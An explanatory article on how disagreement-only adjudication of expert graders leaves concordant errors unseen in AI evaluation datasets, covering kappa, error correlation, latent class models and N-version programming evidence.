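# Errors that go unseen when only expert graders' disagreements are adjudicated

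## How does disagreement-only adjudication work, and which errors does it leave?

Disagreement-only adjudication is a procedure for turning several experts' judgements into one set of labels. It is common in the evaluation of artificial intelligence (AI), because much of what AI systems produce has no answer key. If a chatbot summarises a patient's medical history, for example, someone who knows medicine has to judge whether the summary is sound. Because experts make mistakes, two of them often judge each item separately. If they agree, their verdict stands; otherwise a third expert, often a more senior one, decides.

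Researchers then treat the finished labels as correct. They rank AI models against them, or use them to test whether an automatic grader is good enough to replace people. But two experts can make the same mistake about the same item. Because their verdicts match, nobody reviews the item, and the wrong verdict enters the data with nothing to distinguish it from a correct one.

Here, a grader is a person (or, where stated, a model) who gives a first verdict on an item without seeing anyone else's. An adjudicator settles an item after the graders have finished. An agreed item is one on which all the graders gave the same verdict, and any other item is a split. A reference label is the final verdict against which researchers compute later scores. A concordant error is an agreed item whose shared verdict is wrong.

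### From two verdicts to one label

*ComboShoppingBench* (2026), a test of AI shopping agents that must fill a basket within a budget, shows the steps clearly. Its makers wanted to know whether language models could grade the agents' answers reliably, and for that they needed human labels. They drew 30 responses by one model and broke the grading into 700 small pass-or-fail decisions. Two annotators worked through all 700 independently, without seeing the language models' grades. An expert then reviewed 65 flagged decisions, including every one on which the annotators had split. The expert's decision took precedence, and everywhere else the annotators' shared verdict became the reference label. At least 635 of the 700 labels therefore rest on two annotators and nobody else. (The annotators agreed on 97.59% of decisions, which leaves only about 17 splits, so the expert must have seen some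 agreed decisions too. Flagged items are not a random selection, though.)

In one medical example, experts handled every stage, but they wrote answers themselves instead of grading an AI's. For *Skill-guided agentic reasoning enables longitudinal synthesis of myeloma records at expert-level concordance*, Moll, Lübberstedt and colleagues (2026) needed correct answers to 500 questions about the hospital records of 100 people with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. Two of four oncologists answered each question without seeing each other's answers. They agreed on 326 questions and both abstained on 29, which the researchers dropped. The other 145 went to a senior hematologist, who saw the two answers side by side, with the evidence and comments attached to each, and could adopt either one or write a third. The hematologist abstained on two. That left 469 reference answers, 70% of which were accepted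 without adjudication because the two oncologists had agreed.

Teams handle the last step differently. For *SAFETUTORS*, a benchmark of AI tutors, Hazra, Ghuku and colleagues (2026) had two doctoral students with teaching experience label 900 single replies and 300 longer conversations as safe, unsafe or unsure. The students discussed their disagreements, and a third reviewer stepped in only when both had answered "unsure". When graders give scores, teams must also decide how large a gap counts as a disagreement. In *Risk-centered benchmarking of large language models for AI-enabled counseling*, two ophthalmologists scored five models' answers to 35 questions about thyroid eye disease. They discussed only scores that differed by two or more points, and called on a third expert if discussion failed. The unreviewed scores therefore included one-point disagreements as well as agreements.

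*OMIBench* (Chen, Luan and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar rule to the problems and worked solutions in a benchmark of science-olympiad questions. A blinded auditor checked each primary annotator's work, and a senior reviewer made a binding decision when the two disagreed about something critical, such as whether a solution was correct. OMIBench is a partial exception, though, because senior reviewers also examined afresh a random 5% of new or modified items every week, including some on which the annotator and auditor had agreed.

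### Why only the splits?

Adjudicating only the disagreements saves money and time. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on language-model training with advice on expert annotation, describes domain experts as "an expensive, low-throughput resource". It recommends bringing in a neutral expert only when two annotators deadlock, partly so that the more stubborn of the two does not win by default. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych, 2023), a survey of how researchers build text datasets, also says that having a skilled person inspect every item is slow and expensive, and that software can speed up the work by merging the items on which nobody disagreed.

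Adjudicating only disagreements saves work, but a better argument for it is that it directs the adjudicator to items that contain errors. If two graders must each choose "accept" or "reject", and only one verdict is right, then exactly one grader is wrong whenever they disagree. Reading the items they agree on would mostly confirm verdicts that were already correct.

The cases that graders disagree on also tend to be the harder ones. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) tested this with texts from two earlier studies. For each study, the researchers picked the ten texts on which a set of language models disagreed most and the ten on which they disagreed least, and gave all twenty to two or three subject experts with doctorates. Agreement between experts was 93% on the low-disagreement texts and 60% on the high-disagreement texts. The experiment is small, but it supports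 treating disagreement as a sign of difficulty. It does not show that the low-disagreement texts were labeled correctly, because experts who agree can all be wrong.

### The two cells nobody reviews

Suppose two experts grade 1,000 AI answers. Both accept 600, both reject 250, and they disagree on 150. Suppose also that 36 of the 600 answers both accepted are flawed and 5 of the 250 both rejected are sound, though in practice nobody would know this.

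| Verdicts | Answer is sound | Answer is flawed | Who reviews it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both accept (600) | 564, label correct | **36, label wrong** | Nobody |
| Split (150) | One grader is wrong | One grader is wrong | Adjudicator |
| Both reject (250) | **5, label wrong** | 245, label correct | Nobody |

If a perfect adjudicator settles all 150 splits correctly, the set still contains 36 + 5 = 41 wrong labels. The residual label error, which is the share of all reference labels that are still wrong after adjudication, is then 4.1%. No adjudicator can lower it, because the adjudicator never receives those 41 items. An adjudicator who misjudged one split in ten would add 15 wrong labels and raise the error to 5.6%.

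The procedure is still useful. Each split contains one wrong verdict and each concordant error contains two, so the two graders gave 150 + 82 = 232 wrong verdicts out of 2,000. A single grader would on average have left 116 wrong labels. Adding the second grader and the adjudicator cut that to 41 and required 1,150 extra readings: 1,000 by the second grader and 150 by the adjudicator. Finding the remaining 41 would be much harder than settling the splits, because they lie among 850 agreed items, about one in every 21, and nothing on the surface distinguishes them from the rest.

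The two bold cells show different kinds of error. When both graders accept a flawed answer, the AI system gets credit it did not earn. When they both reject a sound answer, it loses credit it should have received. The first error is more common in the example, at 6% of the accepted answers against 2% of the rejected ones, but these figures are made up for illustration, and a real evaluation could have any mixture.

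*Evaluating DeepSeek in Real-World Clinical Scenarios on Performance and Safeguards* (Yang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) has the same gap. Before testing seven language models on 47 hospital admission notes, the researchers had two specialist physicians check the hospital's recorded diagnosis for each note. They revised a diagnosis if both physicians independently found the same error and agreed on the correction, and a senior physician decided where the two disagreed. If both physicians overlooked an error, the researchers marked the models against the hospital's wrong diagnosis.

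### Percent agreement and kappa

Evaluations that use this design usually report how often their graders agreed. The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of all items on which the graders agreed. In the invented example, it is 850 out of 1,000, or 85%.

Percent agreement can be high by chance when one category is much more common than the other, a well-known weakness that Artstein and Poesio illustrate in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*. In their example, 95% of items belong to one category and 5% to the other. Two people who assigned labels at random in those proportions would match on 90.5% of the items (0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05). An observed agreement of 90% would therefore be slightly worse than random labeling.

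Cohen's kappa is the usual remedy. It takes the agreement observed beyond chance and divides it by the most agreement beyond chance that was possible:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, and a negative value means less. James (2026) explains in *Counting on Consensus* that chance agreement is calculated from how often each grader uses each label. If the 150 disagreements in the invented example divide evenly, so that each grader accepted 675 answers and rejected 325, random verdicts at those rates would match 56.1% of the time. Kappa is then (0.85 − 0.561) ÷ (1 − 0.561), or about 0.66. On a widely quoted scale from 1977, that counts as "substantial" agreement, although Klie and colleagues point out that the cut-offs on such scales are arbitrary.

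Similar percent agreement can come with very different kappas. In *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology*, raters who coded AI diagnoses as correct or incorrect agreed on 574 of 600 responses (95.7%), with a kappa of 0.90. In *ComboShoppingBench*, annotators agreed on 96.0% of their decisions about response quality, but their kappa was 0.23. Most of the shopping labels were "pass", and the kappa formula implies that chance alone would have produced about 95% agreement there, compared with roughly 57% in the radiology study. The shopping annotators' agreement is therefore much weaker evidence of skill.

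Both figures measure reliability, the degree to which graders match one another. They are calculated only from counts of verdicts, so they don't measure whether those verdicts are correct. Kappa discounts the matches that two independent guessers would produce, but not those that arise because both graders believed the same plausible falsehood. Artstein and Poesio make the same point with the example of witnesses to an event, who "may well share the same prejudice while still being objectively wrong". James adds that oversimplified or biased guidelines can produce high agreement by themselves, because everyone applies the same bad rule consistently.

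Reliability still matters. If two graders constantly contradict each other, at least one of them is often wrong, or the question is poor. But reliability is only a precondition for correct labels, and in practice people tend to treat it as a substitute for correctness. Among the dataset papers that Klie and colleagues surveyed, 156 reported an agreement measure. Only 54, or 18% of the papers with manual annotation, estimated an error rate by inspecting labels and counting the wrong ones. With some further assumptions, an agreement rate can also provide some information about mistakes that graders share.

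### When a shared verdict can be wrong

Many real grading questions don't fit the invented example's assumption that every answer is either sound or flawed, and some disagreements involve no mistake. Moll and colleagues had their adjudicator classify the disagreements between the oncologists. In 39.2% of the 143 adjudicated cases, the two answers were equivalent and differed only in wording or format. In another 7.0%, the question or the record was ambiguous, which included questions with more than one defensible reading, and in 3.5% both answers were correct at different levels of detail. So about half of the adjudicated disagreements involved no error by either oncologist. Only 8.4% were conflicts that would have changed the patient's treatment. The radiology raters also disagreed mostly about diagnostic synonyms and closely related terms.

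The same caution applies to agreement. "Concordant error" has a meaning only where something beyond the graders' opinions could show a verdict to be wrong, such as a drug dose in a patient's file or a price that a computer can recalculate. The *ComboShoppingBench* annotators had such a check when they judged whether an agent had reported its costs truthfully, and they agreed on all 114 of those decisions. If both had misread a total, anyone could have proved the mistake afterwards by recalculating it.

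Whether a tutor's reply gives a student too much help is harder to settle this way. Hazra and colleagues found that graders agreed less on questions that relied more on judgement than on fact. Agreement, measured by a version of kappa for larger groups, was 0.82 when undergraduates checked whether a student's question was scientifically well formed and realistic, and 0.74 when doctoral students judged whether an exchange posed the teaching risk assigned to it. Two experienced teachers who both call a reply acceptable may hold a view that a third teacher does not share. James argues that for subjective tasks it can be better to keep the spread of opinions than to force a single answer, and in that case there is no true label that would make the teachers' shared verdict wrong.

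Many evaluations fall between matters of fact and matters of taste, and a written guideline can partly turn taste into fact. If the rules forbid a tutor to reveal the final answer, two graders who pass a reply that reveals it are both wrong, whatever they think of the rule. If the rules require only that the reply be "helpful", a third expert who disagrees with the two graders has added an opinion rather than found an error.

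## Can the agreement rate show how often both graders are wrong?

The agreement rate alone cannot show how often both graders are wrong. For pass-or-fail verdicts, a short calculation shows why and what else an evaluator would need to know.

### One equation, two unknowns

Suppose that every item has one correct verdict. Let e₁ and e₂ be the shares of all items that the first and second grader get wrong. Let d be the share on which they disagree, and let c be the concordant error rate, the share that both get wrong. The first grader is wrong alone on e₁ − c of the items, and the second is wrong alone on e₂ − c. With only two possible verdicts, these are all the disagreements, so:

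d = (e₁ − c) + (e₂ − c) = e₁ + e₂ − 2c

If both graders err at the same rate e, this becomes:

e = c + d/2

Counting the disagreements gives an evaluator d, and therefore the difference between e and c, which is d/2, but it does not determine c itself. In the invented example above, two experts disagreed on 150 of 1,000 answers, so d was 15%. If the concordant error rate was 4.1%, each grader was wrong on 11.6% of the answers. Graders who are each wrong on 7.5% and never share a mistake would also disagree 150 times, and so would graders who are each wrong on 27.5% and share mistakes on 20%. All three cases can produce the same table of verdicts, and so the same kappa.

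The disagreement rate sets a lower bound on the graders' average error rate, which must be at least d/2, but it gives no useful upper bound. The counts are consistent with all 850 agreed answers having the wrong label. That is implausible for two qualified experts, but the reasons for ruling it out come from outside the data. Even if each grader is right more than half of the time, c could be almost 42.5%.

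Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026) prove a general version of this result in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*. They consider a panel of language models that sort items into two classes, and examine what can be inferred from the verdicts about the true share of items in each class. If the models' errors can depend on one another in any way, the verdicts are compatible with every share from 0% to 100%, because the data can't rule out that the verdicts are unrelated to the truth. Collecting more items doesn't change this. Neither does assuming that positive items receive at least as many positive verdicts as negative items do, since the two could receive equally many. The proof uses only the models' verdicts, so it applies equally to human graders.

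Claims that come in contradictory pairs are a partial exception. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the example of "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" and the same sentence with "larger". If two graders each accept both sentences, they must have shared an error, even if we don't know which sentence is true. But if both accept the false sentence and reject the true one, we can't tell them apart from two graders who got everything right without knowing the answer. Such pairs therefore give a minimum for shared error but no useful maximum, and few AI outputs have a natural opposite that experts could grade alongside them.

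### Adding the error correlation

The missing quantity is how far the graders' errors fall on the same items. If the errors were independent, both graders would be wrong on e₁ × e₂ of the items. In general:

c = e₁e₂ + ρ√(e₁(1 − e₁)e₂(1 − e₂))

Here ρ (rho) is the error correlation, the ordinary correlation coefficient between two yes-or-no variables: whether the first grader erred on an item and whether the second did. It is zero when the errors are independent and positive when the graders err together more often than they would if their errors were independent. c cannot exceed the smaller of the two error rates, however strong the correlation, because every shared error counts toward both graders' rates.

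Gorbett and colleagues illustrate the range with error rates of 10% and 5%. Independent errors would coincide on 0.5% of items, and complete overlap would raise that tenfold, to 5%. By the identity for d, agreement would also rise, from 86% to 95%. As long as the error rates stay the same, more agreement means more shared errors. So if two graders agree more often after a joint training session, they may have become more accurate, or they may have started to make the same mistakes.

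The share of the better grader's errors that disagreement exposes is:

1 − c / min(e₁, e₂)

In the same example, it is 90% if the errors are independent and zero if they overlap completely.

All the rates in these formulas, including ρ, must refer to the same set of items. Gorbett and colleagues apply the formulas to false claims only, so their c is the share of false claims that both models accept. Multiplying c by the proportion of claims that are false converts it to a share of all claims. Whether errors are independent also depends on the set. Two graders whose errors are independent among the flawed items and among the sound ones can still have correlated errors over the whole set.

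### The Open Proof Corpus

*The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) shows how much depends on ρ. It contains 5,062 proofs written by language models, mostly for competition problems. The 13 judges, who had all taken part in the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the final stages of their country's selection for it, marked each proof as correct or incorrect. About 10% of the proofs went to two judges, who agreed on 90.4% of them.

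The researchers used that figure to estimate how often a single judge errs. If judges err independently at rate p, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, so 0.904 = (1 − p)² + p². This gives p = 5%, which the researchers describe as a low level of noise. Under the same assumption, both judges were wrong on p², or about 0.26%, of the proofs, which is about one proof in a double-graded sample of roughly 500.

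But independence is only one of the possibilities. For judges with equal error rates, the two formulas above combine into d = 2e(1 − e)(1 − ρ), and a disagreement rate of 9.6% then gives the following:

| Error correlation (ρ) | Each judge is wrong | Both are wrong (c) | Agreed proofs with a wrong label | Judge's errors that disagreement exposes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.1% | 0.26% | 0.3% | 95% |
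| 0.1 | 5.7% | 0.85% | 0.9% | 85% |
| 0.2 | 6.4% | 1.6% | 1.8% | 75% |
| 0.33 | 7.8% | 3.0% | 3.3% | 62% |
| 0.5 | 10.8% | 6.0% | 6.6% | 45% |

Every row fits the observed agreement equally well. If ρ is 0.33, each judge is wrong on 7.8% of the proofs instead of 5%, which would hardly change anyone's opinion of the judges. But both judges are wrong on 3% of the proofs, almost twelve times as many as if their errors were independent.

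Sampling error matters much less. The researchers report a margin of ±2.6 percentage points on their agreement rate, which would put c between 0.13% and 0.43% if the judges' errors were independent. Having two judges grade all 5,062 proofs would narrow that range but would not help estimate ρ.

A coordinator's review of the disagreements gives some evidence about the kind of mistakes the judges made. Most disagreements arose because a judge had overlooked an error in the proof, so the typical mistake was to pass a flawed proof. The judges marked 43% of the corpus as correct, which leaves 57% with a flaw that a judge could overlook.

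Suppose, for simplicity, that judges never reject a sound proof and that they miss flaws independently of each other. To produce the observed disagreement, each judge would have to miss 9.3% of the flawed proofs. Both would then miss 0.86% of the flawed proofs, or 0.49% of all proofs, which is nearly double the earlier figure. The errors coincide more often because they all fall within the 57% of proofs that are flawed. Over the whole corpus, this alone creates a correlation of about 0.04 between the judges' errors, and the correlation will be higher if some flaws are easier to overlook than others.

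The researchers also use the 90.4% as a human baseline when they test language models as proof graders. GPT-5, the best of them, matched the human label on 89.3% of its test proofs in a single attempt. The comparison is fair because both figures measure agreement with a human judge, but neither measures accuracy. The researchers estimate that a single judge is right about 95% of the time.

### Easy and hard items

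*From Annotator Agreement to Noise Models* (Beigman Klebanov and Beigman, 2009) offers a way to estimate how many agreements are due to luck among people who label text for computational linguistics. Its model divides the items into easy ones, which all annotators give the same, reliable label, and hard ones, on which each annotator in effect flips a coin. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman had seen something like this in their own work on metaphor, where annotators who returned to a text after four to eight weeks took back some of their earlier labels.

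Nobody can directly observe which items are hard, but only hard items produce disagreements. If each annotator's answer on a hard item is like an independent flip of a fair coin, the two will agree about half the time. So for every disagreement, there should be about one hard item on which they agreed by luck.

If two annotators agree on 900 of 1,000 items, and both categories are equally common, kappa is 0.8, which most projects would accept. The 100 disagreements suggest that about 100 of the 900 agreed items, or 11%, were also hard items on which the annotators' labels were coin-flips. The true share could be higher, with a 95% upper confidence limit of 13.8%. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman also calculated that, for 95% confidence that no more than 5% of the agreed items were coin-flips, the annotators could disagree on only 33 of the 1,000 items, which corresponds to a kappa of 0.93. Few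 projects with two annotators reach that level. In a real project they cite, the annotators disagreed on 121 of 992 items, which gives an upper limit of 15%.

A coin-flip is not always wrong. When two coins match on a pass-or-fail question, they match on the correct answer about half of the time. One would therefore expect about 50 wrong labels among the 900, and the limit of 13.8% corresponds to roughly 7% wrong. (Beigman Klebanov and Beigman might not call these labels wrong at all. They argue that hard items in linguistics have no correct label that current theory can determine, unlike most medical conditions, where a true diagnosis presumably exists.)

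In the model, both annotators give the same wrong label to 50 of 1,000 items, a concordant error rate of 5%. If all the items were equally difficult and errors were independent, the same 90% agreement would imply a rate of only 0.28%. The model's annotators guess independently, with even odds, but only on the same 200 hard items. Because all their errors fall on those items, the errors have a correlation of 0.44 over the whole set. Estimates that treat every item as equally likely to mislead a judge, like the one for the Open Proof Corpus, can therefore be far too low.

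The 13.8% is not an upper limit on wrong labels either, because the model assumes that nobody errs on easy items. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman acknowledge that this is a simplification and suggest extending the model to allow for occasional random errors on easy items, but that would still omit misconceptions that the annotators share. If both judges confidently pass a routine-looking proof despite a gap, they agree, so the model treats the proof as easy and the estimate stays the same, however many such proofs there are.

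### Latent class models

Latent class models are a more general family of methods for estimating error rates without an answer key. The analyst assumes that each item belongs to a hidden class, such as sound or flawed, and looks for the class sizes and error rates that would make the observed verdicts most likely.

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed a well-known version for patient records, in which observers can make mistakes and nobody knows the patient's true response. The calculation starts from a rough guess at the error rates and works out how likely each item is to belong to each class, giving more weight to the more reliable observers. It then uses those probabilities as a provisional answer key to estimate the error rates again, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change. This produces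 an error rate for each observer and a probable label for each item.

Two graders' verdicts on one set of items do not provide enough information to work out how often both are wrong. The verdicts form a table with four cells, which must add up to the total number of items, so only three can vary freely. Even if the graders' errors are independent, there are five unknowns: how often each grader passes flawed items, how often each rejects sound ones, and what share of the items is sound. *Measuring diagnostic accuracy in the absence of a "gold standard"*, a review of methods for psychiatric diagnosis, makes the same point about the usual table of agreement between raters.

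Dendukuri and Joseph (2001), in *Bayesian Approaches to Modeling the Conditional Dependence Between Multiple Diagnostic Tests*, give an example with two medical tests rather than two graders. Of 162 Cambodian refugees to Canada, 125 tested positive for the parasite *Strongyloides* on a blood test, but only 40 did on a stool examination. The results fit a perfect stool examination with an infection rate of 25% and a perfect blood test with a rate of 77% equally well. They also fit everyone being infected, in which case both tests were wrong about the 35 people who tested negative twice. The concordant error rate is zero in the first two scenarios and 22% in the third.

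Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, got around the shortage of data by applying the same two tests to two populations with different rates of the disease. Each population contributes three independent numbers, making six. If each test has the same error rates in both populations, there are also six unknowns: two error rates for each test, plus the share of people with the disease in each population. Hui and Walter tried this on two skin tests for tuberculosis, with 555 people from a school district and 1,322 from a study at a sanatorium. They estimated that the tests missed 3.4% and 3.1% of cases, close to the 3.0% and 3.3% that the tests missed among 362 patients with culture-proven tuberculosis.

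An evaluator could imitate this design by having two experts grade outputs from a strong and a weak AI system. But this would work only if the experts missed the same share of flaws in both batches, which is doubtful if the stronger system's flaws are harder to spot.

The method also requires conditional independence, meaning that among items with the same true status, an error by one test must not make an error by the other more likely. Hui and Walter consider this reasonable for tests that work in unrelated ways, such as an X-ray and a blood test. Their own example doesn't fit that description well, because both tests look for a reaction in the skin of the arm. Their estimates imply that only about one of the 367 people at the sanatorium who tested negative on both had tuberculosis. The comparison with proven cases doesn't confirm this number, because it measured how often each test missed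 a patient, not how often both missed the same patient.

A latent class model that assumes conditional independence rules out any tendency for graders to make the same errors, so it attributes all agreement beyond chance to the truth. Shared errors then count as evidence that the graders are accurate. If two of three graders tend to miss the same flaws and the third catches them, the first two will seem reliable and the third too strict. Pepe and Janes (2005), in *Insights into Latent Class Analysis*, worked out how the estimates depend on the raw data and concluded that they "have no basis" when the assumption fails. They advise against using the approach in practice. Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson (1999), in *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard*, call independent errors "a highly questionable assumption in most cases".

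Language models that act as graders clearly do not err independently. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine model judges were all wrong on 51 items, about 5% of the total. If their errors were independent, the expected number would be less than one. Gorbett and colleagues used Dawid and Skene's method to estimate a ceiling on the rate of errors that two models share, and the measured rate exceeded it for many pairs. Human experts may share fewer or more errors than these models do, but their verdicts alone are not enough to tell which.

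### What replaces independence

Later latent class models allow errors to depend on one another, but each has to make another assumption instead. The most direct approach is to add terms for the dependence. Dendukuri and Joseph add one for infected people and one for uninfected people, which raises the number of unknowns from five to seven, while the data still provide three numbers. Standard methods need at least four tests to estimate such a model. Schoneberg, Kreienbrock and Campe (2021), in *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis*, had the same problem in veterinary medicine, where adding a dependence term left too little information for a unique answer.

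With only two tests, Dendukuri and Joseph use expert opinion to supply the missing information. Specialists in tropical disease judged that the stool examination detects between 7% and 47% of infections and the blood test between 63% and 92%. These ranges make some of the competing explanations more plausible than others. But the data cannot fully correct the ranges, which continue to influence the results however many people are tested. Similarly, an evaluator who starts out convinced that experts rarely make the same mistake could double-grade any number of items and remain convinced.

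Another approach is to assume that cases differ in some hidden respect that affects every test. For example, a severe infection puts more parasites under the microscope and so is easier to detect. In grading, the equivalent might be how conspicuous a flaw is. This resembles dividing items into easy and hard, but on a continuous scale. The analyst has to assume how the hidden quantity varies between cases and how it affects each test.

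The data rarely help in choosing between these models. Albert and Dodd (2004), in *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models*, showed that models with different forms of dependence can fit the same results equally well and still give different error rates. *Latent Class Analysis*, a review of the problem in studies of schistosomiasis, another parasitic disease, reports that two common forms of dependence are typically very difficult to tell apart with ten tests or fewer, and two graders amount to only two tests.

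A small number of true labels helps much more. According to a National Institutes of Health summary of later work by Albert and Dodd, the choice of model makes little difference once researchers know the true status of even a small percentage of cases. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer show that outside evidence can also give firm limits without any model of how errors depend on one another. In the invented example, both experts accepted 600 of the 1,000 answers, and adjudicating only disagreements would leave those 600 unchecked. If an independent check established that at least 90% of them were sound, then at least 540 of the 1,000 answers would be sound, and at most 60 of the jointly accepted ones could be concordant errors, whatever the value of ρ.

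## Why do expert graders miss the same flaws?

Two experts who never see each other's verdicts can still miss the same flaws because some flaws are harder to spot. Almost any mathematician will notice a wrong sum in the first line of a proof, but half of them may miss an unjustified step deep in a long argument. Shared training, shared instructions and the style of AI-written text can further increase the overlap in what experts miss.

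### Uneven difficulty

Suppose that each flawed output contains one flaw, and let m be the probability that a randomly chosen expert misses it. Two experts who work separately will both miss it with probability m². The overall rate of joint misses is the average of m² across all the flaws, which equals:

joint miss rate = (mean of m)² + variance of m

The first term is the rate of joint misses we would see if graders' errors were independent. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if every flaw is equally hard to spot. Uneven difficulty can therefore only increase joint misses among graders from the same pool.

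Suppose that experts miss half of the flaws 5% of the time and the other half 55% of the time. On average they miss 30%, so independent errors would lead two experts to miss 9% of the flaws together. In fact they both miss 0.25% of the easy flaws and 30.25% of the hard ones, or 15.25% overall. The extra 6.25 percentage points are the variance. Among 1,000 flawed outputs, the verdicts would look like this:

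| Flaws | Both experts catch it | Split | Both miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 easy flaws | 451 | 48 | 1 |
| 500 hard flaws | 101 | 248 | 151 |

The adjudicator sees mostly hard flaws, which is what the design is meant to achieve. But for every five hard flaws that reach the adjudicator, another three pass with both experts' approval. Among the flawed outputs, the experts' errors have a correlation of about 0.30, although neither expert influenced the other. (The model of easy and hard items by Beigman Klebanov and Beigman is a special case, in which m is either zero or 50%.)

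### Programs that fail together

Engineers met the same problem in the 1980s, when they tried to make software more reliable by having several people write the same program separately. A computer would run all the versions and accept the majority's answer. This method, called N-version programming, would be very reliable if the versions failed independently.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why separately written programs might not fail independently. For each possible input, they considered the proportion of programmers whose version would fail on it. Two versions fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, and the difference equals the variance of that proportion. This is the formula above with programs in place of graders. They also proved that versions fail independently only if the proportion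 is the same for practically every input. By the same reasoning, hiding graders' verdicts from each other prevents copying but doesn't make their errors independent.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine wrote 27 versions of a small missile-defense program without discussing it with each other. Every version had to pass 200 trial cases before the researchers ran it on a million more. Each was right on more than 99% of the tests, and six never failed. Two or more versions failed together on 1,255 tests, compared with about 126 expected if they had failed independently at their observed rates. One version from Virginia failed on 323 tests, and one from Irvine failed on all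 of the same tests.

The experiment involved programmers rather than graders, and only one small program. Some supporters of N-version programming attacked it, and the researchers answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Shared errors can be harder to detect among graders than among programs. Two programs that fail on the same input may produce different wrong answers, which a comparison would reveal. But when graders can answer only "pass" or "fail", two wrong verdicts on the same item always match, so comparing them can't reveal the error.

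### Shared knowledge

About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found involved two or more programs. One part of the task was to decide whether three points lie on a straight line. A program can check this by measuring the angle at one of the points, which is 0 or 180 degrees if the points are in line. More than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. Four others compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in theory but goes wrong in borderline cases because computers round numbers.

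The researchers attributed these faults to gaps in the programmers' understanding of geometry and numerical analysis. In their preliminary analysis, every shared fault involved programs from both universities, so a common teacher can't be the whole explanation. Even the most experienced real-time programmer's program shared several faults with others. Two graders with the same gap in their knowledge would likewise both pass an answer containing a mistake that the gap kept them from recognizing.

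A wrong reference answer can also lead graders who know the subject well to miss the same flaws. *IMProofBench* (Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of research-level mathematics problems, shows graders the question and its author's sample solution next to the model's proof. Another mathematician reviews each sample solution beforehand, which reduces the risk, but any error the reviewer misses will reach every grader of that question. About 30% of the chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam, a widely used AI test, are likely wrong, according to a 2025 report by the research organization FutureHouse that the paper cites. Two graders who trust a wrong key will both accept wrong answers and reject correct ones.

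### Shared instructions

Programmers who work from the same specification can all be misled by it. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), which reviews the earlier research, reports that one analyst identified ambiguities and omissions in specifications as important causes of common faults. (Knight and Leveson didn't think this explained their results, because they had used an earlier project's experience to correct the specification.)

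If a rubric omits a kind of flaw, all the graders who use it may ignore that flaw. Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025), in *Plausibility as Failure*, had three evaluators grade chatbots' answers in three rounds. The researchers had planned to include criteria for the credibility of sources, but dropped them from the first round after a problem pasting the citations into the grading materials. In that round, no grader could take points off on those criteria for invented sources.

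Whether this counts as an error depends on what the label is supposed to mean. An answer with invented sources may satisfy every criterion in the rubric, so a label that means "meets the rubric" would be correct. If readers take the same label to mean "sound answer", it is wrong, and adding graders who use the same rubric won't correct it.

### Shared evidence

Graders can also agree because they have all seen the same incomplete evidence. In *Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring*, Wang and Sang (2026) studied language models that can use tools, such as a program that tests code. A model requests a tool by writing specially formatted text, which other software must recognize. The researchers used an automatic classifier to count the requests this software missed, and had two annotators check 98 outputs to measure the classifier's accuracy.

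The researchers stored only the first 4,000 characters of each output, and ten of the 98 outputs reached that limit. Any request after that point was "invisible to all three", meaning both annotators and the classifier. All ten came from the largest model, which supplied 40 of the 98 outputs. The classifier had also counted the most overlooked requests for that model.

These errors don't show up in the agreement statistics. The annotators agreed on 61 of the 62 outputs that looked identical to both of them (kappa = 0.967). All 62 were short enough to escape the limit, so these figures don't cover the ten that were cut off. Including those ten in the calculation still could not have revealed a request that neither annotator had seen.

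The researchers discovered an earlier truncation only because the first annotator and the classifier had read different amounts of text. The annotator's copies ended after 2,400 characters, while the classifier had read the full stored texts. When the classifier flagged a request that began at character 2,585, the researchers investigated the disagreement and found that the annotator couldn't have seen the request.

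The final labels came from a form of disagreement-only adjudication. A third person decided the 15 cases where the two annotators and the classifier didn't all agree, and the other 83 labels stood. If both annotators and the classifier agreed that a shortened output contained no request, nobody checked whether one had been lost.

### "No error" as the default verdict

A grader who stops looking before finding a flaw will pass the output. Fatigue and haste therefore push graders' verdicts in the same direction, toward passing.

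If both graders lose concentration on the same flawed answer and guess at random, they will both pass it only a quarter of the time. Half of the time they will disagree and send it to the adjudicator. But if each of them instead passes whatever looks acceptable, they will always both pass a flawed answer that looks acceptable.

Wang and Sang traced 11 of the first annotator's disagreements with the classifier to the order in which the annotator had read the text. In each case, the apparent tool request came after a block of code. The annotator read the code, concluded that the model had answered directly, and stopped before reaching the request. When the researchers presented the relevant passages on their own, 10 of 13 disputed labels changed. The second annotator mostly did not make this mistake, so here the error caused disagreements, but two annotators with the same reading habit would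 have agreed.

Most people read from top to bottom, so graders who run out of time are all more likely to miss flaws near the end of a long answer. In the formula above, m is higher for those flaws, which increases the variance of m.

### Flaws surrounded by good work

Graders can easily stop checking an AI-written answer too soon, because most of what surrounds a flaw may be correct. Schmitt and colleagues read models' proofs and graders' comments and observed that a flawed proof often contains just one false claim or extra assumption. That step makes the problem much easier, and the model may confidently call it a "well-known result". Different models sometimes make the same false step independently, which can make it look like common knowledge. A grader who marks several models' proofs in a row could find it more convincing each time.

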